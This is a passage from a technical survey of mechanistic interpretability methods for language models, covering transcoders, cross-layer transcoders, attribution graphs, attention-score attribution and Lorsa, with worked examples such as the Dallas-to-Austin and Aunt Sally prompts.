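The strength a_i depends on the prompt, but the weight d_i · e_j is the same for every prompt, and anyone with the transcoders can compute it without running the model.

Suppose that the later feature has the encoder direction (0.5, 1). A surname feature writes in the direction (1, 1) and a sports feature in the direction (2, −2). The fixed weights are then 1.5 for the surname feature and −1 for the sports feature. With all offsets at zero and nothing else in the residual stream, two prompts might give:

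| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of surname feature | 4 | 1 |
| Strength of sports feature | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution of surname feature | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Contribution of sports feature | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 3 × (−1) = −3 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.5 |
| Strength of later feature | 5 | 0 |

The two weights are the same for both prompts, so the prompt affects the result only through the strengths of the earlier features and the single threshold at the later one. On prompt B, a slightly stronger surname feature would change nothing, because the sum would still be negative. A fixed weight also doesn't show whether the two features it connects are ever active together, so a strong link may never have any effect on real text.

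The formula leaves out the rescaling that the model applies to the residual stream before each layer, which varies with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the activations. The constant is the same for every contribution to a given layer at a given token, so it doesn't change their ranking. The formula also leaves out whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and it covers only direct effects. If one feature affects another through a layer in between, researchers have to trace each step separately.

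Information from other tokens arrives through attention heads. A head multiplies the other token's residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and by an attention weight that depends on the prompt, so the contribution becomes

attention weight × a_i (W_OV d_i · e_j)

This again contains a fixed part. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights as given and don't try to explain them.

Researchers can also compare a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to see directly which tokens would activate it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top results included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These results alone suggested a feature for Polish and similar surnames.

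To find a circuit, the researchers start from one active feature, calculate how much each earlier feature and attention head contributes to it, and keep the largest contributors. They repeat this for each contributor they keep, then merge the resulting paths into a graph.

### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A transcoder might be less accurate than an SAE, because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion. They trained several transcoders and several SAEs at one layer of each model, with different penalties on feature strength. They then compared each one's loss increase with its L0.

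In all three models, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs for the same number of active features, and their advantage seemed to grow in the larger models. However, the researchers chose the learning rate by testing transcoders and used it for both. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders.

Later work with more closely matched training supports the same conclusion. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs with identical architectures and training setups in FLUX.1, an image generator. In all six configurations, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs, or modestly more accurate, at the same L0.

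These comparisons measure how well each method reproduces the layer's output, not whether its features match anything in the model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested for such a match by training a small language model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at once. Most of the neurons were easy to interpret, so they could serve as the correct features. The researchers then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, both with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the directions that the neurons write. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

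The setup strongly favours the transcoder, which has almost exactly the same form as the layer it imitates. An ordinary MLP layer has many more active neurons and may have no such list of units to recover. Even with these advantages, the transcoder's match was far from perfect.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how readable the features were. They took 50 random features from a transcoder at one layer of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs, then judged each feature by its strongest activating texts without knowing which model it came from. The transcoder and SAE had similar L0 and similar effects on the language model's loss.

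| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the difference is negligible. However, 16 of the SAE's interpretable features seemed to detect a particular token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's. This suggests that the transcoder's features captured more of the context, but the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

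Researchers have since applied transcoders to newer models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a public set of transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, each with 163,840 features regardless of model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also builds its circuits from per-layer transcoders.

### Identifying features without seeing the text

If the links are accurate, researchers should be able to use them to work out what a feature does before looking at the texts that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on nine features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They could use the weights, the feature strengths and the circuits on particular prompts, but couldn't see the prompts. In most of the studies they also didn't allow themselves to see which first-layer features were active, because those can reveal individual tokens.

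One feature was strongly active at token 37 of a hidden prompt. The circuit led back to first-layer features at the same token that respond to semicolons, so token 37 was probably a semicolon. At token 36 the circuit contained a feature for years such as 1973 and 1966. Token 35 contributed through a feature with strong fixed links to English and Eastern European surnames, and token 31 through a feature for opening brackets. The researchers guessed that the original feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the text and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

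They counted five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly guessed that the feature was largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that the feature responded to biology as a field of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. In the other, they proposed phrases such as "with a total estimated", which matched many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones.

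This is a stricter test than explaining a feature whose examples the researcher has already seen, because the explanation could easily have been wrong. However, the researchers judged their own guesses, and they tested only nine features from one layer of a small model.

One of the partial successes also exposed an inaccuracy in the transcoders. The researchers guessed that a feature responds to past-tense synonyms of "catch", but it responds only to "caught", and mainly in sentences like "He was caught". They compared this sentence with "He caught the ball", first in the original model and then with transcoders in place of all the earlier MLP layers:

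| | "He was caught" | "He caught the ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.97 | 0.81 |
| Earlier MLP layers replaced | 16.45 | 9.00 |

The transcoders lost much of the distinction between the two uses of the word. The citation feature also weakened after the replacement, from about 12 to 5 on test citations. A circuit can therefore lead to the right description of a feature even when the transcoders reproduce its behaviour poorly.

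### The greater-than circuit

Given the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit in which the eleventh MLP layer is important, and studied that layer's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same behaviour with transcoders, using 100 prompts with starting years from 1700 to 1799.

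The researchers looked at the eleventh-layer features that varied most across the prompts. These received their main input from first-layer features for two-digit numbers, through an attention head in the tenth layer. The researchers also found first-layer features for two-digit numbers when they used the fixed weights, which they calculated without any prompt. The model's vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens and only 100 two-digit numbers, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three most variable eleventh-layer features were active for particular ranges of years and raised the scores of later years.

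To see how many units the explanation needs, the researchers kept only the k most variable features in that layer and set the rest to zero, then did the same with neurons. They measured success as the total probability of later years minus the total probability of years up to and including the starting year. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally, and they also reported results without it. Leaving it out makes the explanation neater, but someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which feature to remove. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer's performance.

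More recent results weaken the contrast with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that around half of the active features in late layers closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the real MLP layer's response to small input changes less closely.

### The skip transcoder

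A transcoder with few active features has difficulty imitating the parts of an MLP that respond to almost everything in the input. Near any input, an MLP layer behaves much like a large matrix. If a transcoder has 32 active features, its output can respond to small changes in at most 32 independent directions, while the residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path from input to output. They call the result a skip transcoder:

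TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

Suppose a layer returns half of its input plus a few specific additions. An ordinary transcoder has to use its features to compute both parts. In a skip transcoder, W_skip can halve the input while the features compute the additions. W_dec and W_skip start at zero and b_dec starts at the average MLP output, so the skip transcoder initially outputs that average for every input.

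Paulo and colleagues found that the extra path reduced the error without lowering interpretability scores, and McDougall and colleagues also found skip paths helpful in Gemma Scope 2. The links remain simple too. If an earlier feature i acts on a later feature j through the linear path of a layer between them, its contribution is

a_i (W_skip d_i · e_j)

which is again a strength times a fixed weight, apart from the rescaling before each layer. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to work well for tracing circuits, but they didn't test this.

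The drawback is that nobody has divided the linear path into features. If an important step passes through W_skip, the explanation contains a matrix with hundreds of rows and columns instead of a named concept. Paulo and colleagues suggest splitting the matrix into its main directions, but leave this to future work.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

It is also possible to keep SAEs and make the links between them easier to read. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on an MLP layer's input x and another on its output y. Their loss adds a penalty on the links:

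L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

J_ij is the change in output feature j for a small change in input feature i. It is the same sum over neurons as in the link formula above, and the table of these values is the Jacobian. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. If both dictionaries have about 32,000 features, the Jacobian has around a billion entries for each token. But TopK leaves only k features active on each side, so with k = 32 only 1,024 entries can differ from zero. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so training with the penalty takes only slightly longer than training two SAEs separately.

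A transcoder replaces the MLP layer, and each of its features represents a piece of the layer's computation. Jacobian SAEs leave the layer in place and describe which input features each output feature depends on. Because the layer's real neurons still connect these features, the links between them still depend on the prompt, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. Farnik and colleagues don't think a meaningful numerical comparison of the two methods is possible yet, because they are used to answer such different questions.

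In one layer of Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the links much sparser, leaving far fewer large entries in the Jacobian. SAEs trained with this penalty preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs and had similar automated interpretability scores. As a control, the researchers repeated the training on models with randomised weights. The links were less sparse in these models, and the penalty increased their sparsity less. This suggests that the sparse links partly reflect something the model has learned.

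Since the Jacobian only describes small changes, Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They lowered input features by 1, compared with a typical strength of 2.5, and the Jacobian predicted the size of the effect almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the relationship was linear for 88%, shaped like a JumpReLU for 10%, and neither for 2%.

These tests changed one feature and held the others constant, so they show that a link is nearly linear on a given prompt, but not that its slope is the same on other prompts. The slope seems to vary moderately. In the researchers' statistics for the same layer of Pythia-410M, the median link had an average size of about 0.0007, and the median standard deviation across texts was about 0.0003, though most pairs of features occurred only a few times in the sample.

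It is also unclear how much the individual links explain. In one of the strongest links, both features were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". A link between two features that respond to the same thing gives little idea of what the layer has computed. Farnik and colleagues say such pairs are subtle to interpret and leave this to future work.

So far, the method covers one layer at a time and an older type of MLP, although the researchers expect it to extend easily to the gated type used in most recent models. The gain in sparsity may also depend on the layer. *SCALAR* (2025) measures how sparsely SAE features interact in very small language models, where a lower score means sparser interactions. Jacobian SAEs scored lower than ordinary TopK SAEs in two of the four MLP layers and higher in the other two, including about seven times as high in the first layer.

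## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits in small models with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, turned this into a method for graphing the steps behind a model's next token on a single prompt. Their transcoder features can write to several layers. They also add the transcoder's errors back on each prompt, so the graph accounts for the whole output. They demonstrated the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

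### Features that write to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer of the model. The features at layer ℓ read the residual stream at that layer:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, W_enc^ℓ is the encoder and a^ℓ holds the feature strengths. A per-layer transcoder works the same way up to this point, but its features write only to the output of their own layer. In a CLT, the reconstruction of layer ℓ's MLP output is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

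ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Each feature therefore has one strength but a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. This makes a CLT much larger than a set of per-layer transcoders. The research model has 17 MLP layers, so its CLT needs 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared error, added up over the layers:

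L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

The other penalises active features:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

In this formula, W_dec,i^ℓ is all of feature i's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero, then levels off at 1. It is about 0.1 when the quantity in brackets is 0.1, 0.76 when it is 1, and 0.995 when it is 3. A very strong feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, which makes the penalty close to a count of the active features. Without the multiplication by the length of the decoder vector, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder direction to match.

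Writing across layers makes circuits simpler. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 of a model each add a little to the same direction, which promotes the names of sports. Per-layer transcoders need three features for this, and a graph built from them will show a chain of near-identical features, each promoting the next. A CLT can use one feature at layer 5 that writes to all three outputs. The penalty favours this, since one strongly active feature adds about 1 to the penalty however many layers it writes to, while three add about 3.

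Replacing the chain with a single feature skips a step that the model took if layer 6 of the original model responds to what layer 5 has just written.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features in total for the research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers are still changing the design. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, gives each token a budget of active features, and the transcoder learns during training how to divide it among the layers.

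### The replacement model and its local version

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting a trained CLT for the language model's MLP layers. At each layer, they compute the CLT's features from the residual stream and use the CLT's reconstruction in place of the MLP's output. The attention layers work as usual.

The replacement model isn't a very good copy of the original. Even with the largest CLT for the research model, its top token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts. One reason is that errors compound. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer receives a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already distorted.

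For any one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token), the factors by which it rescales the residual stream before each layer, and the outputs of its MLP layers. They then fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values in the local replacement model. At every layer and token, they also add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction. With these changes, all activations and next-token scores exactly match those of the original model.

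Freezing both attention and rescaling removes the remaining nonlinear steps between features. The only nonlinear parts left in the network are the features' own thresholds, so researchers can divide each feature's input exactly among its sources.

The exact match is not evidence that the CLT is good. A CLT whose features were never active would also produce a perfect local replacement model, because the error terms would contain the entire MLP outputs. Even a CLT with small errors could compute its outputs differently from the original model. Suppose a layer squares its input and an imitation of the layer doubles the input. At an input of 3, the layer returns 9 and the imitation returns 6, so the error term is 3 and the corrected imitation also returns 9. If the input rises to 4, the layer returns 16, but the corrected imitation returns 8 + 3 = 11.

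Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison with a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. They measure mechanistic faithfulness by how well the two models agree after their internal activity is changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that a bound on the transcoders' approximation error doesn't bound the error in the links. A researcher who sees a small average error therefore still doesn't know how wrong a particular link may be.

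### From the local model to a graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms, and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active on three tokens appears as three nodes. Nobody knows what produced the part of the output that the features missed, so error nodes have no incoming edges and tracing backwards stops at them.

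An edge gives the direct effect of a source s on a target t:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

The strength of the source is a_s, and w_(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two nodes in the local replacement model. For two features, the virtual weight is

w_(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J^ℓ e_t

The sum runs from the layer where s reads to the layer just before t. The vector d_s^ℓ is what s writes into layer ℓ's output, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J^ℓ combines every linear route between them, including the direct path along the residual stream and those through attention heads with frozen patterns.

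Suppose a source feature at layer 1 writes (1, 0) into that layer's output, (0, 1) into layer 2's and (2, 2) into layer 3's. A target feature on the same token at layer 3 has the encoder direction (2, 1), and no attention head is involved. The writes to layers 1 and 2 give a virtual weight of 2 + 1 = 3. The write to layer 3 doesn't count, because the target reads the residual stream before that layer's output is added. If the source has a strength of 2, the edge is 2 × 3 = 6.

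In the local replacement model, though not in the original model, the link between two features is linear by construction, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. This is an advantage over the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, where the links were gradients that might not hold for larger changes.

### Indirect influence and pruning

About a hundred features are active on a typical token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the parts that matter, researchers need to calculate each node's influence on the output along all paths, including indirect paths through other nodes.

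They drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A_ij is the share of node i's input that comes from node j. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, A³ gives those that arrive in three, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because edges only run forwards through the model. The right-hand side is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1 − r).

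In a small made-up graph, the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature F, 0.3 from feature G and 0.1 from an error node. F gets all its input from one token, and G gets half from F and half from that same token.

| Node | Direct influence on the output | Indirect influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Feature G | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Error node | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
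| Token | 0 | 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.9 | 0.9 |

The totals add up to more than 1 because influence along a path is counted at every node on it. The token and the error node, where all the paths begin, add up to 1. A tenth of this output comes from the error node, which represents what the features don't explain.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes and edges and removes the rest. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes to a tenth and lose 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so they also group similar features by hand into "supernodes". Some researchers save memory by leaving nodes out even earlier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, computed edges for only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt.

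Dropping the signs means that two strong inputs to a feature both rank as important even if they almost cancel and have little combined effect.

### Weights that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. To describe connections between features more generally, researchers can use just the fixed part of each virtual weight, which runs directly along the residual stream, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. With millions of features, this method suffers from interference. Every feature has some weight to every other, even those it is never active with. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

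They reduced the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] ÷ E[a_j]

V_ij is the original weight from feature i to feature j, and E is the average over a large sample of text. An original weight of 5 is adjusted to 0 if the two features never occur together, while a weight of 0.5 is adjusted to 2 if the source has an average strength of 4 when the target is active. Many more of the game feature's top connections made sense after the adjustment.

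However, some of the connections that ranked highest after the adjustment had extremely small original weights. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which features are active together, which can happen without one causing the other. The adjustment also handles inhibition badly, because a source that switches its target off is rarely active alongside it, so its adjusted weight is close to zero even if its effect is large.

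### Reading a graph: the National Digital Analytics Group

Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym. The tokeniser marks capitals with a separate token, and "dag" is a single token, so the model had to select all three letters at once.

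The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as a group. Attention heads carry information from this group to the last token of the prompt, where it activates features that promote a D in the right position. The path from "Analytics" leads in the same way to features that promote an A in second place, which the researchers label "say _A". Features labelled "say DA_" receive input from both words. The paths then meet in features labelled "say DAG", which raise the score of the output token.

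Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. These edges represent information that attention heads deliver without further processing by an MLP layer.

Two more groups of features on the last token help explain why the model writes an acronym at all and why it doesn't begin again with N, which the letters alone don't account for. One group is active inside acronyms, and the other is active on an N at the start of an acronym. Both have positive edges to "DAG".

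The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. This is odd, because the model has to represent that the N already stands for "National" in order to start with the next word. The researchers suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of every feature in a group and measured the effect on the other groups and on the output in the original model. Because CLT features write to many layers, they made the change over a range of layers, left the rest of each MLP output in that range as it was, and let the model run normally afterwards. Suppressing the features for each word also suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_".

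These results agree with the graph, but the test is less strict than it sounds. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, so the test, like the graph, leaves out any effect that a word has through attention. For each group, they also chose the range of layers that lowered the output score most. This choice matters because "Analytics" acts mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond, which can't respond if the range includes those layers.

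### Why addition needs intermediate features

An attribution graph can also reveal a step that a person might not have expected. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "calc: 36+59=", one path in the graph works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. The paths combine into features for a sum of 95.

Between the inputs and these features, Ameisen and colleagues found what they call lookup table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They argue that the model needs something like this. A feature's input is a sum, so with fixed attention it consists of a part that depends on the first number, a part that depends on the second, and a constant. If h(x, y) is the input for x + y, it follows that

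h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Suppose a feature is meant to respond whenever the sum is 5. Both terms on the left must exceed its threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too, and the feature will also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can pick out a sum in one step, so the model has to detect particular combinations first and then merge them.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Its last digit is what adding 9 and 9 would give. But when the researchers suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, the model answered 91, while the same logic would give 92. They therefore caution against reading too much into the first result.

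### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One case resembles the Kobe Bryant example of Templeton and colleagues, who could identify features that mattered for "Sacramento" but couldn't show that one feature led to another.

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have inferred the state and then looked up its capital, or relied on an association between Dallas and Austin learned from its training text. In the graph, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and both these and the features promoting a capital lead to features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found some shortcut reasoning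 alongside the two steps.

The researchers then inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

Inhibition alone is fairly weak evidence, since damaging almost any part of a model can change its answer. A swap is more convincing because it tests for a specific new answer. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and collected the California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with some other places also worked, but the researchers had to inject the features more strongly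 when the place wasn't a US state.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that the Texas features are a real intermediate step. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because this kind of intervention guarantees that some direct effects on features in the early layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on the changes in the model's answers. They fixed the labels and groups before running the tests, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

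The researchers also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases they published capture only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas case shows that the method can work, but a new user can't tell from it how often to expect success.

### The circuit-tracer library

People outside Anthropic can run the method on open models with circuit-tracer, a free software library. The library's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, describes code that computes, prunes and displays a graph, and changes features to test it. The library accepts both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. Users can also run the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in a browser. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, they select nodes in a graph and then strengthen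 or weaken them.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have together replicated and extended the original work. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the library now also works with per-layer TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

### What frozen attention hides

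Attribution graphs show what an attention head copied, but not why it copied from that token. This omission matters little for some prompts, but for others the missing explanation is the only interesting part.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally" token directly to the output. This edge shows that the model output "Sally" because an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the head attended to that token rather than another.

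Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it answers "B". The graph shows an edge from the "B" in the list to the "B" in the answer. The model must have used the knowledge that 1945 is correct, but this knowledge affected which tokens the attention heads attended to, so it is missing from the graph. According to Kamath and colleagues, many prompts are like this, and the original graphs are useless for them.

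### Explaining where heads look

Their remedy relies on how a head calculates attention. Before the softmax, the score for looking from token q to token k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W_QK is a fixed matrix for the head. If SAEs describe both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with offsets and errors

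Feature i is active at the query token, the one attending, and feature j is active at the key token, the one it may attend to. Each feature has a strength a and a direction v. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by size and read the labels of the largest. They call this a QK attribution, after "query" and "key".

They also need to know which heads carried a given edge, and here transcoders get in the way. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and at every layer in between the information may pass through any head or none. With 12 heads per layer and five layers, that makes 13⁵ possible routes, or about 370,000. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. The contribution of head h to an edge is then

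a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention of h from t's token to s's token

where V_h and O_h are the matrices with which the head reads and writes.

The drawback is that links through MLP layers again vary with the prompt. The researchers also tried keeping transcoders and adding sparse features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. For now, the group that introduced CLTs has gone back to SAEs for this purpose, which suggests that the two programmes differ less than their founding arguments imply.

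For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that bring "Sally" forward seem to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." just before them. When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the relevant heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensate for those that stop attending. When they froze the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

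In the multiple-choice case, the heads favour tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Removing this feature from option B and adding it to A or C changed the model's answer to that option. But the researchers couldn't work out in detail how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

The method also led the researchers to a mechanism they hadn't predicted. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits and passes on a signal that the statement is plausible. Another set attends to "banana" if the colour clashes and signals that the statement is discordant. The researchers found no clear evidence of the mechanism one might expect, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated colour. Changing these heads' input at the colour word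 from "yellow" to "red" was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without any clear sign that the model works out the sum first.

These cases are handpicked, though the interventions make them fairly persuasive. The method explains attention scores but not the attention pattern. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the softmax gives the first 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 5, the first token's share drops to 12%, although the explanation of its own score is unchanged. Finding which other tokens mattered still takes manual inspection. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" also leaves out position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts.

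*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* studies the same question without a dictionary of features. It splits the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a few interpretable components, some of which represent semantic categories.

### Replacing the attention layers too

Naming the heads behind an edge is only helpful if each head does something a person can describe, and many don't. A 2026 article in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a head that helps the model keep track of line width but also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of a long word such as "interpretability".

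He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. They address it with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. They train many small heads to reproduce the output of an attention layer, with only a few active on each token. Each head writes along a single direction, so it can behave like a feature. Some of these heads are cleaner versions of familiar ones, including induction heads.

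OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders. The group introduced the combination as the "complete replacement model" in the February 2026 release notes of *Llamascopium*, its library for training sparse dictionary models. By April, Lin and colleagues had made it available on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs that contain both Lorsa and transcoder nodes. For each Lorsa node, a user can see which features at the two tokens, singly and in pairs, made it attend from one token to the other. The published Lorsa for the first layer has about 16,000 units, of which 64 are active per token.

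In principle, this closes more of the gap than Kamath and colleagues' method, since the steps through both kinds of layer now consist of sparse units and the transcoders keep their simple links. But it may be less accurate, because each replaced layer adds its own error. The Anthropic researchers returned to SAEs because these errors built up. Neuronpedia doesn't report how much of a typical graph consists of error nodes, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters is probably far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. I consider complete replacement models promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated their advantage on a large model.

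Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention, then builds attribution graphs with CLTs. In ten graphs from four simple tasks, explaining 90% of the links between features required on average 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the effect, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. The graphs are much easier to follow, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may solve the same tasks differently.

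## The case for using the model's own neurons and weights

SAEs, transcoders and Lorsa are separate models that need training, and they all leave errors that the explanation can't account for. The language model's own neurons and weights need no extra training and reproduce its output exactly. Researchers moved away from them because they seemed impossible to interpret. Some now argue that neurons are more usable than researchers had assumed, while others split the weights into new units or train models whose weights are simple enough for people to understand.

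### Circuits made of neurons

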